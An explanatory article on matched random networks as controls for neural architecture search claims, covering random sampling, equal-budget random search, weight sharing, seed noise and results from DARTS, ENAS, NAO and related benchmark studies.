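# Matched random networks as a control for architecture search claims

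## What an architecture claim says, and what a random network can test

A matched random network is a neural network with randomly chosen connections or operations that shares selected properties, such as size, with a network researchers want to test. Researchers need this control because new designs tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once, and a higher score does not show which of the differences produced it. If a random network of the same size, with the same training, scores just as high, then the new design's specific structure did not produce the gain. Researchers have run such controls on networks found by automatic search, networks copied from the wiring of animal brains, networks pruned of most of their connections, and networks designed by language models.

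### Networks, sizes and recipes

A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label by passing numbers through a series of simple operations. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) represents a network as a graph in which each layer is a node, and an edge from one layer to another means that the later layer takes the earlier one's output as its input. The simplest graph is a chain. Many networks branch, and some have skip connections, which carry an early output past several layers to a later one.

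Most operations contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network makes few errors on example data. The architecture is the graph's operations and how they connect, regardless of the weights' values. In *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) distinguish the two by timing. Training learns the weights from data, but a person or search program must choose the number of layers and the number of neurons in each before training starts.

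The parameter count is roughly the number of weights. Multiply-adds, often labelled FLOPs, count the arithmetic needed to process one input. Networks with the same parameter count can need different numbers of multiply-adds, because a convolution, the standard operation on images, applies the same small filter at every position and so reuses its weights. For example, a 3×3 convolution with 36 input channels and 36 output channels, where a channel is one of the parallel feature maps in a layer, has 9 × 36 × 36 = 11,664 weights. On a 32×32 image it is applied at 1,024 positions, which takes about 11.9 million multiply-adds. On a 16×16 image the same weights need a quarter as many. Depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and width is the number of channels or neurons in a layer.

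The training recipe is everything about training other than the architecture, including the number of epochs (passes through the data), the learning rate, data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and regularisation. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually end with slightly different scores.

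### How a search picks an architecture

Neural architecture search (NAS) is an automatic procedure that picks an architecture from a search space. Elsken and colleagues divide it into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the method may return, the search strategy decides which of them to try, and performance estimation gives each one a score. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the whole problem as

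$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a).$$

For each architecture *a* in the space *A*, training finds the weights *w\** with the smallest error on the training data. The search then looks for the architecture whose trained version has the smallest error on separate validation data.

Common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ architectures, according to White and colleagues. The most popular kind uses cells, which are small graphs of operations. The search designs one or two cells, and the full network stacks copies of them in an arrangement that people chose beforehand. The cell space of the DARTS method, which many later papers reuse, contains about 10¹⁸ architectures, all with the same hand-designed outer skeleton. A random draw from such a space therefore randomizes the cells but not how they are stacked.

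Scoring the candidates takes the most computation. Before 2018, a typical search trained each candidate fully, measured its accuracy and discarded the weights; one search used 450 GPUs for three to four days. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) proposed sharing weights instead. Every candidate is part of one large graph with a common set of weights, and is scored by running that part with those weights. The paper's searches took less than 16 hours on a single GPU. However, the score is only a proxy for what the candidate would reach after training on its own, and the two scores may rank the candidates differently.

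Three search methods often appear in work on random controls. ENAS (Pham and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller network that picks promising parts of the large graph. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) puts a weighted mixture of all candidate operations on every edge of the cell, adjusts the mixture by gradient descent and keeps the strongest operations. *Neural Architecture Optimization* (NAO; Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2018) represents architectures as points in a continuous space, moves the points towards higher predicted accuracy and converts them back into architectures.

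Two benchmarks are just as common. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour images in ten classes, scored by accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly. Penn Treebank is a body of English text on which a network predicts the next word. The score is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

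### Rival explanations of a gain

An architecture claim means that a different structure would have scored lower with the size, the training recipe and everything else held fixed. A published score rarely settles that, because many steps separate it from the search. Liu and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 with 8 cells and 16 channels, ran the search four times and kept the cell with the best validation result. They then built a network of 20 cells and 36 channels and trained it for 600 epochs with additional regularisation. They chose 36 channels to match the size of competing networks, around 3 million parameters, and they reported the mean of ten training runs. Even with these controls, most of the steps in this procedure can change the score whatever the cell's structure.

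Any of the following can explain a measured gain, alone or together with others:

- The search space may be so well designed that nearly everything in it scores high. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%.
- The training recipe may be better. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite a gain of 3 percentage points in the DARTS space from longer training, augmentation, regularisation and extra channels combined. Choosing the best architecture gave less than 1.
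- The network may be larger. Pham and colleagues capped their recurrent networks at 24 million parameters because bigger ones can learn to store more information.
- The network may be deeper. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues the number of cells, which people set by hand, affected accuracy much more than the random choice of cell did.
- Someone may have made more attempts. The best of twenty noisy scores is on average higher than the best of five, even if all the candidates are equally good.
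- The seed may have been lucky. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, and accuracy moved by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most.
- The structure may really be better.

The effects of the training recipe and the architecture are especially easy to confuse when one procedure changes both. To separate them, *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compares a language-model agent with three other conditions: a fixed default network, a search that tunes only the training settings, and a random architecture search. The improvement from the default to the best tuned run measures the recipe's contribution, and any further improvement from the agent counts as the architecture's contribution.

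Since these gains are often a fraction of a point, the spread of scores matters as much as their average. The 214 random networks had a mean score of 97.03% and a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean) of 0.23 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 0.23 points of the mean, so a searched network at 97.2% would not stand out from the random ones.

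A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equal. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto et al., 2019) reports a p-value of 0.73 for a comparison of ENAS with random architectures on Penn Treebank. If the two were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in nearly three out of four comparisons. This does not mean there is a 73% probability that they are equal. The p-value also depends on the number of runs and how noisy they are, so a few noisy runs can easily give a large p-value even when the difference is real, and many runs can give a tiny one even when the difference is trivial.

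Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs that have the same order in both rankings, minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures under two seeds, and tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means that about a quarter of the pairs swapped order when only the seed changed. A single run of each architecture is therefore weak evidence that one in this space beats its neighbour.

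### Three random comparators

Random networks can rule out some of these explanations, but which ones depends on how researchers draw them. Lindauer and Hutter define two procedures that sound alike. The first, random sampling, draws a single architecture from the search space and returns it. Because it involves no selection, it takes almost no compute, and its expected score is the average over the whole space. Researchers estimate that average by training several draws and taking the mean; Yang and colleagues used eight for each method they tested. A searched network that beats random sampling is better than an average draw from the same space trained with the same recipe.

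Random search samples many architectures, evaluates each with a short or full training run, and keeps the best. Lindauer and Hutter recommend running it for as long as the method being tested and with the same evaluation. A method that beats this baseline has found a better architecture than random sampling did with equal effort.

The choice between them can change the conclusion. In the sample of 214, the average draw scored 97.03% and the best draw 97.56%. A searched network at 97.4% would comfortably beat random sampling but lose to a random search that found the best draw. Such a search would require 214 full training runs, so the comparison would be fair only for a method with a similar budget. This is why Lindauer and Hutter want both comparisons. A strong average draw points to the search space and the recipe, and only a win over random search is evidence for the search method.

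*Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), on networks that recognise emotions from images of the eyes, includes both random sampling and random search. The searched network scored higher than the mean of 10 random architectures and higher than the best of 100, selected using a shared set of weights. As expected, the random search scored higher than the random sampling. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), by contrast, random search and an evolutionary search used the same space, starting architecture and recipe, and each won on three tasks.

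Authors do not use the terms "random search" and "random sampling" consistently, so a reader has to check the procedure. Yu and colleagues call their policy a "random search policy", but it draws one architecture per run and trains it, which is random sampling in Lindauer and Hutter's terms. The random baseline in the DARTS paper is a random search, because for CIFAR-10 Liu and colleagues trained 24 architectures for 100 epochs each and took the best.

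Neither comparator, as defined, holds size fixed. A random architecture from the same space may have far fewer weights than the searched one, or more. The comparators also don't apply to a network that came from no search space, such as one copied from a brain. For these cases researchers use a matched network, which keeps chosen properties of the network under test and randomises the rest. A size-matched control has the same parameter count or the same number of multiply-adds, and a depth-matched control has a longest path of the same length. These controls test whether the network's structure matters when size or depth is held equal.

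A rewired network is a stricter control. Degree-preserving rewiring repeatedly picks two connections, such as *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, and replaces them with *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. Each node keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, but the pairings between nodes are scrambled. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system with a rewired version and a looser random graph. All three had 45,669 nodes, 1,513,231 connections and 734 trainable parameters.

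The comparison also had to control for the networks' starting weights. In a first comparison with the looser graph, both networks started from weights that earlier training had adapted to the fly's wiring, and after five training steps the fly network's error was 0.18 lower. This advantage disappeared when both started from the same random initialisation. Dhiman followed the networks for only ten steps, so the result concerns early learning, but it shows that an advantage due to the starting weights can be mistaken for one due to the wiring.

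Rewired controls can differ in what they preserve. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) compares three ways of putting a brain network's original connection strengths back onto shuffled wiring. One assigns them at random, and another arranges them so that the total strength at each node stays almost unchanged. If a brain network beats only the first control, it may do so because of where its strong connections are, since that control changes both their placement and the wiring.

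"Random" here refers to the control network's structure. Researchers usually train the control with the same recipe as the network under test, and both start from random initial weights, as nearly all networks do. In some studies, the control stays untrained because the tested network itself has fixed weights. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), for example, studies an untrained network whose connections come from the nervous system of a fruit fly larva, and compares it with 1,000 rewired controls that are also untrained.

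## Random sampling: comparing a searched network with the average of its search space

An architecture drawn at random from the search space uses the outer skeleton, list of operations and training recipe that people chose before the search began. A searched network's score therefore counts in favour of the search only by the amount it exceeds the average score of these random architectures.

### Measuring the average

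To estimate that average fairly, researchers train each random architecture from scratch using the same recipe as the searched network. They also have to repeat the search, because it starts from random values and may end on a different architecture each time. Yang and colleagues ran each search method eight times to match their eight random draws, and Yu and colleagues used ten of each. Both teams varied the search seed between runs but kept a single seed for the final training.

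Earlier comparisons used fewer random architectures. Yu and colleagues point out that the ENAS paper reports the result of only one, and that on Penn Treebank the DARTS paper reports the best of eight, picked after only 300 epochs. Picking the best that early is risky, because when Yu and colleagues tracked the ranking of 32 architectures over 1,000 epochs, some early leaders later fell behind.

Eight draws may seem hopelessly few for a space of 10¹⁸ architectures. They would be, if the aim were to find a particular one. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) keeps the chance of drawing a given architecture apart from the accuracy it reaches after training, and the distinction helps here. With *N* uniform draws from *M* architectures, the chance of hitting one chosen architecture is

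$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^N \approx \frac{N}{M},$$

which is practically zero for eight draws from 10¹⁸. But the error of an estimated average doesn't depend on *M*. It is typically σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across the space. For the 214 random networks that Yang and colleagues trained, σ was 0.23 points, so a mean of eight draws is typically off by about 0.08. If the searched mean is equally uncertain, the difference between the two is typically off by about 0.12. Eight runs of each will therefore miss a gain of 0.1 points but easily reveal one of 0.5.

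### What "uniform" means

Uniform sampling draws from a list of encodings, the strings or tables of numbers that describe architectures. Encoding the same search space differently can change its average.

In the DARTS space, a random draw assigns each edge of the cell one of eight operations with equal probability. Suppose a cell has eight edges and four of the eight operations contain weights. The average cell then has four operations with weights. Adding two convolutions to the list of operations raises this average to 4.8, so the average network grows, even though the space still contains every old architecture.

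Duplicates also shift the average. NAS-Bench-201 is a public table of trained accuracies for 15,625 cells. Each edge in a cell has one of five operations, including "none", which passes nothing on. If the only edge into a node is "none", the operation on an edge leaving that node hardly matters. Five encodings then describe what is in effect one network, and a uniform draw picks it five times as often as a network with a single encoding. Gandhi, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *LESS*. Their search moves through continuous numbers, many of which decode to the same architecture, so they discard repeats after decoding. White and colleagues warn that even small changes to an encoding can significantly affect a search.

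Random sampling can favour networks of a certain size. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling*, drew 5,000 random architectures from a space of networks designed for phones. The vast majority needed between 300 and 400 million multiply-adds, because medium-sized networks have many more encodings than small or large ones. Their search found networks ranging from 289 million multiply-adds, with 77.67% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection, to 610 million, with 80.03%. A search in this space could therefore beat the random average by more than a percentage point just by favouring large networks. Xue and colleagues started their own search from an even spread of sizes by dividing the range of multiply-adds into equal intervals and picking some of the random architectures from each.

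The DARTS space has the same weakness. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (Zhang and Ding, 2023) cites a Kendall's tau of 0.52 between parameter count and accuracy there, which means the larger network is more accurate in about three pairs out of four. A search method that favored operations with many parameters would therefore beat the average random sample. Random sampling can't distinguish this preference from an ability to find good structures unless the samples match the searched network in size.

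### Ten searches against ten random draws

Yu and colleagues tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO with the code and settings their inventors released. The methods searched for a recurrent cell on Penn Treebank and for a convolutional cell in the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. A recurrent cell is the small graph that a language network applies to each word in turn. The p-values compare each method with random sampling.

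| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | p-value, Penn Treebank | p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44 ± 0.19 | – | – |
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On Penn Treebank, ENAS and DARTS were indistinguishable from random sampling, and NAO was worse. Random sampling also produced the best single cell in the experiment, with a perplexity of 57.60.

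CIFAR-10 is less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion suggests. Yu and colleagues write that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling, yet their own p-values for ENAS and NAO are 0.01 and below 0.005. By the usual convention those are significant differences. What the authors seem to mean is that the differences are small, and that is a separate matter. NAO's advantage of 0.42 points amounts to 42 more correct labels on 10,000 test images, which few users would notice. But it is more than twice the standard deviation of the random scores, and NAO's average network beat even the best of the ten random ones, which reached 96.74%. So in this space NAO did find better architectures than an average draw. There was just very little to gain. (A second table in the paper gives slightly different means for ENAS and random sampling, 96.76% and 96.48%, which doesn't affect the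 point.)

That second table also includes BayesNAS, a method that prunes connections from a large graph, which averaged 95.99%, half a point below random sampling. The table also shows why the search has to be repeated. When Yu and colleagues retrained the published DARTS cell, it reached 97.15%, but their own ten DARTS searches averaged 96.62%, and the best reached 96.80%. Comparing the published cell with the random average would have suggested a gain that a new user of DARTS should not expect.

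### Spaces small enough to check

If a search only ties with random sampling, either nearly all the networks in the space are about equally good, or better ones exist and the search fails to find them. Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases in spaces where they knew the score of every architecture.

For language, they reduced the recurrent cell from twelve nodes to two. With four possible operations per node, this leaves 2! × 4² = 32 architectures. They trained each one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU hours, and used its mean result as the true score. The average validation perplexity was 69.69 and the best was 65.38, so a search could improve on the average. None of the three methods found the best architecture in any of its ten runs. ENAS returned the same architecture every time, with a perplexity of 69.99. DARTS never found one of the top five, whereas ten random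 draws would have about an 82% chance of including at least one.

The image experiments used NASBench-101, a public table of trained accuracies for 423,624 cells. All three methods beat the space's average of 90.93%, with ENAS averaging 91.83%, DARTS 92.21% and NAO 92.59%. This is weak evidence of a successful search, because the average is easy to beat. The best cell reaches 95.06%, only about 4 points above the mean, yet the standard deviation is 5.84, so the space must contain a long tail of very bad networks that lower the mean.

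Ranks are more informative in such a space. The best cell that ENAS found in ten runs ranked 96,939th, behind more than a fifth of all cells. DARTS's best ranked 57,079th and NAO's 19,552nd. If *r* is the rank of a method's best cell and *r*<sub>max</sub> the number of cells, the probability that ten random draws all rank below it is

$$p = \left(1-\frac{r}{r_{max}}\right)^{10}.$$

This gives 0.07 for ENAS, 0.24 for DARTS and 0.62 for NAO, as Yu and colleagues report. (The formula in their appendix is one minus this, but their numbers fit the version here.) Even NAO's score overstates how well it searched. Its final choice always came from the random architectures it started with, so in this space it was in practice a random search.

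### How shared weights mislead a search

All three methods score candidates with shared weights, and Yu and colleagues suspected that these scores were wrong. To check, they trained a set of shared weights by giving each small batch of training data to a randomly chosen architecture. They then ranked the architectures by their scores with those weights and compared this ranking with the true one. They repeated the experiment with ten seeds.

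In the 32-architecture space, Kendall's tau was −0.004, so the shared weights carried no information about which cells were better. In NASBench-101, tau fell from 0.441 for cells with four nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven. A tau of 0.195 means the shared weights ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A plausible reason is that training each architecture adjusts the shared weights to suit that architecture, and the resulting compromise suits some architectures better than others. Yu and colleagues tested this by fixing two nodes of a recurrent cell and varying only the third, which gave twelve architectures that share different numbers of weight matrices. The architectures that shared no matrices performed best, and performance worsened as sharing increased.

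To remove the suspected cause, they ran ENAS and NAO on NASBench-101 again with the true accuracies from the table instead of scores from shared weights. ENAS's average rose from 91.83% to 93.54% and NAO's from 92.59% to 93.08%. The probability of beating ten random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. This is good evidence that the search strategies worked and that inaccurate scores had worsened their results. It isn't a practical remedy, though. The true accuracies were available without further training only because someone had already trained all 423,624 cells.

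Weight sharing does not always fail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that in 2018 Gabriel Bender and colleagues found a strong correlation between candidates' performance with shared weights and their performance when trained separately, using a training scheme that randomly drops paths from the large graph. Much depends on how the shared weights are prepared, as Gandhi and colleagues found in 24 paired searches on NAS-Bench-201. One search in each pair gave the shared weights six short training updates before scoring a candidate, and the other gave them none. The updates mainly helped the search select from the architectures it came across. The best of these improved by only 0.05 points, but the gap between it and the architecture the search finally returned shrank from 1.28 points to 0.75.

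### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang and colleagues asked whether the problem was general. They collected eight methods, most of them descendants of DARTS, and tested them on CIFAR-10, on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and on three collections of sports scenes (Sport8), indoor scenes (MIT67) and flowers (Flowers102). The methods use different search spaces and recipes, so comparing their accuracies directly would mix up the search with everything else. Instead, the team compared each method with random draws from its own space, using what they call the relative improvement:

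$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

Here *Acc<sub>m</sub>* is the mean accuracy of the searched networks and *Acc<sub>r</sub>* is that of the random networks. Yu and colleagues' figures for NAO on CIFAR-10 give 100 × (96.86 − 96.44)/96.44 = 0.44. Yang and colleagues also measured 0.44 in their own experiment.

| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
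|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Thirteen of the 40 entries are negative, and only PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random sampling on the other four. Yang and colleagues suspect that the methods' settings were tuned on CIFAR-10 and didn't transfer to the other datasets.

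Some of the negative results are too small to matter. Sport8 has 1,579 images, a fifth of them for testing, so each test image accounts for about 0.3 points, and DARTS's −0.13 there is a difference of less than one image per run. The losses of 2 or 3 percent are harder to dismiss.

RI ignores how much improvement the space allows. On CIFAR-10, even a search that always found the best of the 214 random DARTS-space networks (97.56%, against their average of 97.03%) would have an RI of only 0.55. Compared with that, DARTS's RI of 0.32 is respectable. It corresponds to about 0.31 points, or 1.35 standard deviations of the random scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a network that far above the mean beats roughly nine in ten random networks. A low RI can therefore come from a weak search or from a space whose best networks are only slightly better than its average, and distinguishing the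 two requires the whole distribution of random scores.

### A space with few bad networks

The narrow spread of the 214 scores suggested that the DARTS space contains few bad architectures. Yang and colleagues then tried to make the space worse by replacing its operations with a crude set: four plain convolutions with filters from 1×1 to 11×11, two kinds of max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch), a skip connection and "none". They trained 56 random architectures from the new space with the same recipe, and the distribution of scores moved down by only 0.18 points.

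They concluded that the choice of operations matters little and that the engineered cell structure probably accounts for most of the performance. However, the crude networks' larger size may have offset some of the disadvantage of their design. With 36 input and 36 output channels, a plain 11×11 convolution has about 157,000 weights, compared with about 11,700 for a plain 3×3 one, and the original DARTS operations use even fewer.

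In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Efficient Neural Architecture Search for Sentence-Pair Tasks*, MacLaughlin, Dhamala and colleagues (2020) used ENAS to design a replacement for the LSTM, a standard recurrent cell, in networks that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one configuration, the ENAS cells beat the LSTM by an average of 1.7 points on three datasets. But they also had more parameters, so the team repeated the experiment with ten random cells from the same search space and the same amount of tuning. The random cells beat the LSTM by about 2.6 points, so the gain came from something other than ENAS's choice of cells, perhaps their size or general form. In another configuration, ENAS beat the random cells by 1.3 points. Because the tuning also picked the best of the ten random cells, the experiment is closer to a comparison with random search than with the average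 of the search space.

Both explanations for a tie applied in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, the DARTS space offered at most about half a point over its average. The 32-architecture space and NASBench-101 offered much more, but the searches missed it because of misleading scores. Search does win when candidates get reliable scores. On NAS-Bench-201, Gandhi and colleagues list an average of 93.92% over 500 runs for evolution without weight sharing, and 93.70% for random search, which is a stronger baseline than the random average. With so many runs, the difference is certainly real, though again small. ENAS and DARTS are at 54.30% in the same table. Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025), in *confopt*, attribute such collapses in DARTS largely to cells overfilled with skip connections, which have no weights.

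Random search can do badly when the search space is large and diverse. White and colleagues cite work showing this, and *AutoMem* (2026) provides an example from outside neural networks, in designs for the memory of a language-model agent. Most of ten random designs scored below the 65.0 that the agent reached with no memory. The best random design reached 69.7, and a guided search reached 71.5. Beating the average random design proves very little in a space like this, because the agent with no memory also beats it.

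### The random average in recent papers

Researchers still tested methods like DARTS mainly on the DARTS search space long after these results. Zhang and Ding ranked eight methods published between 2020 and 2022 and found that adjacent methods differed by 0.012 points on average, while retraining a single network can change its score by more than 0.1. In 2025, Jha and colleagues still described the benchmark as saturated, with many reported improvements within the noise.

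Gandhi and colleagues' 2026 method averages 96.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the DARTS space, slightly below the 97.03% of Yang and colleagues' random networks. But the two papers may have trained their networks differently. Yu and colleagues' random draws from the same space averaged only 96.48%, and the gap between the two random averages is larger than any gain over random sampling that a search method achieved in their experiment. We therefore can't conclude from the first two averages that the new method is no better than chance. To test that, a paper needs to train random draws with its own recipe. The main selling point of Gandhi and colleagues' method is speed, since a search in this space takes about 44 minutes on one GPU, but drawing an architecture at random takes almost no time.

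Some recent work reports the search-space average. In *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks*, for example, the searched network beat it. Each random block in that space is a 3×3 convolution block, a 5×5 convolution block or a skip, so a random network skips a third of its blocks on average and is shallower than the space allows. Extra depth could therefore explain some of the searched network's advantage, but probably not all of it, because the searched network also beat two networks in which every block was a convolution.

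More often, papers report only a random search, which can't replace the average. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* infers from a good random search result that its space has a high density of strong candidates. This inference is weak because a random search keeps only its best draw. Even if only one candidate in twenty were strong, 60 draws would include at least one strong candidate 95% of the time. The mean of the draws would test the claim directly. *RAISE* (2026), which applies architecture search to systems that look up documents before answering questions, reports both the mean and the best score for one dataset. The average random trial scored 0.066, and the best within a budget of 30 trials scored 0.113.

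The random average is most useful in spaces where scores vary widely, but some studies of such spaces omit it. Jha and colleagues compared seven search methods on nine variants of the DARTS space but did not include random sampling. The ranking of the methods changed from one variant to the next. In a variant with a single large cell, the architecture found by DARTS averaged 76.0% over nine training settings, and the one found by PC-DARTS, a later method, averaged 86.8%. Without random draws from that variant, we can't know whether PC-DARTS searched well or DARTS did worse than chance.

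## Random search with the same compute budget

The best of many attempts tends to be good, even when the attempts are random. A search method therefore has to beat the best network that random sampling finds with the same compute, not just an average random network.

### What extra attempts are worth

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one random architecture scores below *x*. The best of *n* independent draws scores below *x* only if all *n* of them do, so

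$$P(\text{best of } n < x) = F(x)^n.$$

Take the DARTS space, where the random networks of Yang and colleagues averaged 97.03% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single draw has a 92.4% chance of scoring below 97.36%. The chance that eight draws all do so is 0.924⁸, or about 53%. A single draw therefore passes 97.36% about once in thirteen tries, while the best of eight passes it almost half the time. The average score of the best draw grows with the number of draws:

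| Random draws | 1 | 8 | 24 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the best (%) | 97.03 | 97.36 | 97.48 | 97.61 |

Without any search method, picking the best of eight random networks gains 0.33 points over drawing one. That is close to the 0.31 points DARTS gained over the random average in the same team's experiments. Further draws add less and less, probably even less than the table shows, because the bell curve predicts about 97.67% for the best of 214 draws and the actual best was 97.56%.

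Part of the 0.33 points is luck. The top network usually had a favourable seed as well as a good structure, and retraining removes the seed's contribution. Yang and colleagues' repeated runs differed by 0.13 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.115 from the seed alone. Variances add, so the seed accounts for 0.115² out of 0.23², or a quarter of the total variance. After retraining, the best of eight should keep about three quarters of its lead and score around 97.28%, whereas a paper that reports the run used to pick the network includes the full 0.33 points.

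It is also easy to undercount the searches behind a result. The published DARTS cell for CIFAR-10 was the best of four searches, so a random search needs the compute of all four for a fair comparison.

### Random search with early stopping

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) argued that earlier papers had given random search far too few attempts. It got one per benchmark in the ENAS paper, and 8 and 24 in the DARTS paper. One reason is that full training took a lot of compute. In the DARTS paper's baselines, each random architecture took half a GPU-day for language and four GPU-hours for images.

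Li and Talwalkar made the budget go further with ASHA, short for asynchronous successive halving, a general method for tuning machine-learning systems. It draws architectures at random but stops training the poor ones early. With their settings it works like this:

1. Draw an architecture at random and train it for one epoch.
2. Compare it with the other architectures that have had one epoch. If it is in the top quarter, continue training it to four epochs.
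3. Apply the same rule at four epochs, at 16 and so on, each time giving the top quarter four times as much training, up to a maximum of 300 epochs.
4. Whenever a GPU is free and no architecture qualifies for more training, draw a new one.

"Asynchronous" means that no architecture has to wait for a whole round to finish. Suppose 256 architectures enter, 64 of them reach 4 epochs, 16 reach 16 epochs, four reach 64 epochs and one reaches 256 epochs. If training resumes where it stopped, this takes 1,024 epochs, less than the 1,200 needed for four full trainings of 300 epochs each.

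On Penn Treebank, ASHA tried over 300 architectures in two GPU-days, the same compute that DARTS used. On CIFAR-10 it tried over 700 in nine GPU-days, compared with ten for Li and Talwalkar's own run of DARTS. ASHA saves time by dropping weak architectures early, so it can discard one that starts slowly but ends well. Early rankings can be wrong in this search space. When Li and Talwalkar retrained the cells from four DARTS searches, the cell that led after 100 epochs was last after 600.

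### Random search with shared weights

Li and Talwalkar's second baseline uses weight sharing, as ENAS and DARTS do, but has no controller and no gradient-based choice of operations. For each small batch of training data, it picks a random architecture from the large graph and updates only the weights that this architecture uses. After training the shared weights, it uses them to score new random architectures (2,000 on Penn Treebank, 5,000 on CIFAR-10) and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search with four seeds, trained the four winners from scratch and chose the best of them for the final evaluation. DARTS goes through the same stages, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of how each method chooses an architecture.

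The next table gives the final results. The CIFAR-10 column shows the percentage of images misclassified. Each number with a ± is an average over ten training runs of one architecture.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
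| DARTS, run by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |
| ASHA | 56.4 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |

DARTS appeared to lead the old random baseline by 3.7 points of perplexity, but it leads ASHA by only 0.7. On CIFAR-10, its lead falls from 0.53 points to 0.27 when ASHA is the baseline. Much of the apparent benefit of DARTS's search thus came from trying more architectures.

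Li and Talwalkar also conclude that ASHA does at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks, but the evidence for this is weaker. On CIFAR-10, they compare the published ENAS error of 2.89% with 2.85% from ASHA's best training run, but ASHA's average was 3.03%. With a standard deviation of 0.13, the best of ten runs should beat their average by about 0.2 points through chance alone. On Penn Treebank, ASHA's perplexity of 56.4 is close to the published 56.3 for ENAS, but Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS figure, and Liu and colleagues had measured 58.6 for the same architecture with their own code.

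Random search with shared weights did even better, reaching a perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank and beating DARTS, but it reached only 56.5 when Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole procedure with new seeds. When the winners of the two runs were selected, after 300 epochs, their validation perplexities were 63.8 and 63.9. Their results diverged only during the 3,600 epochs of final training. The one-point difference between two runs of the same method is five times the published gap between it and DARTS, so we can't tell from this benchmark which method is better.

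The comparison on CIFAR-10 is clearer and slightly favours DARTS. Li and Talwalkar ran random search with shared weights six times, with errors from 2.85% to 3.00% and an average of 2.92%. Both DARTS results are better than the best of the six. The advantage over the average is around 0.15 percentage points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, and the architectures also differed in size.

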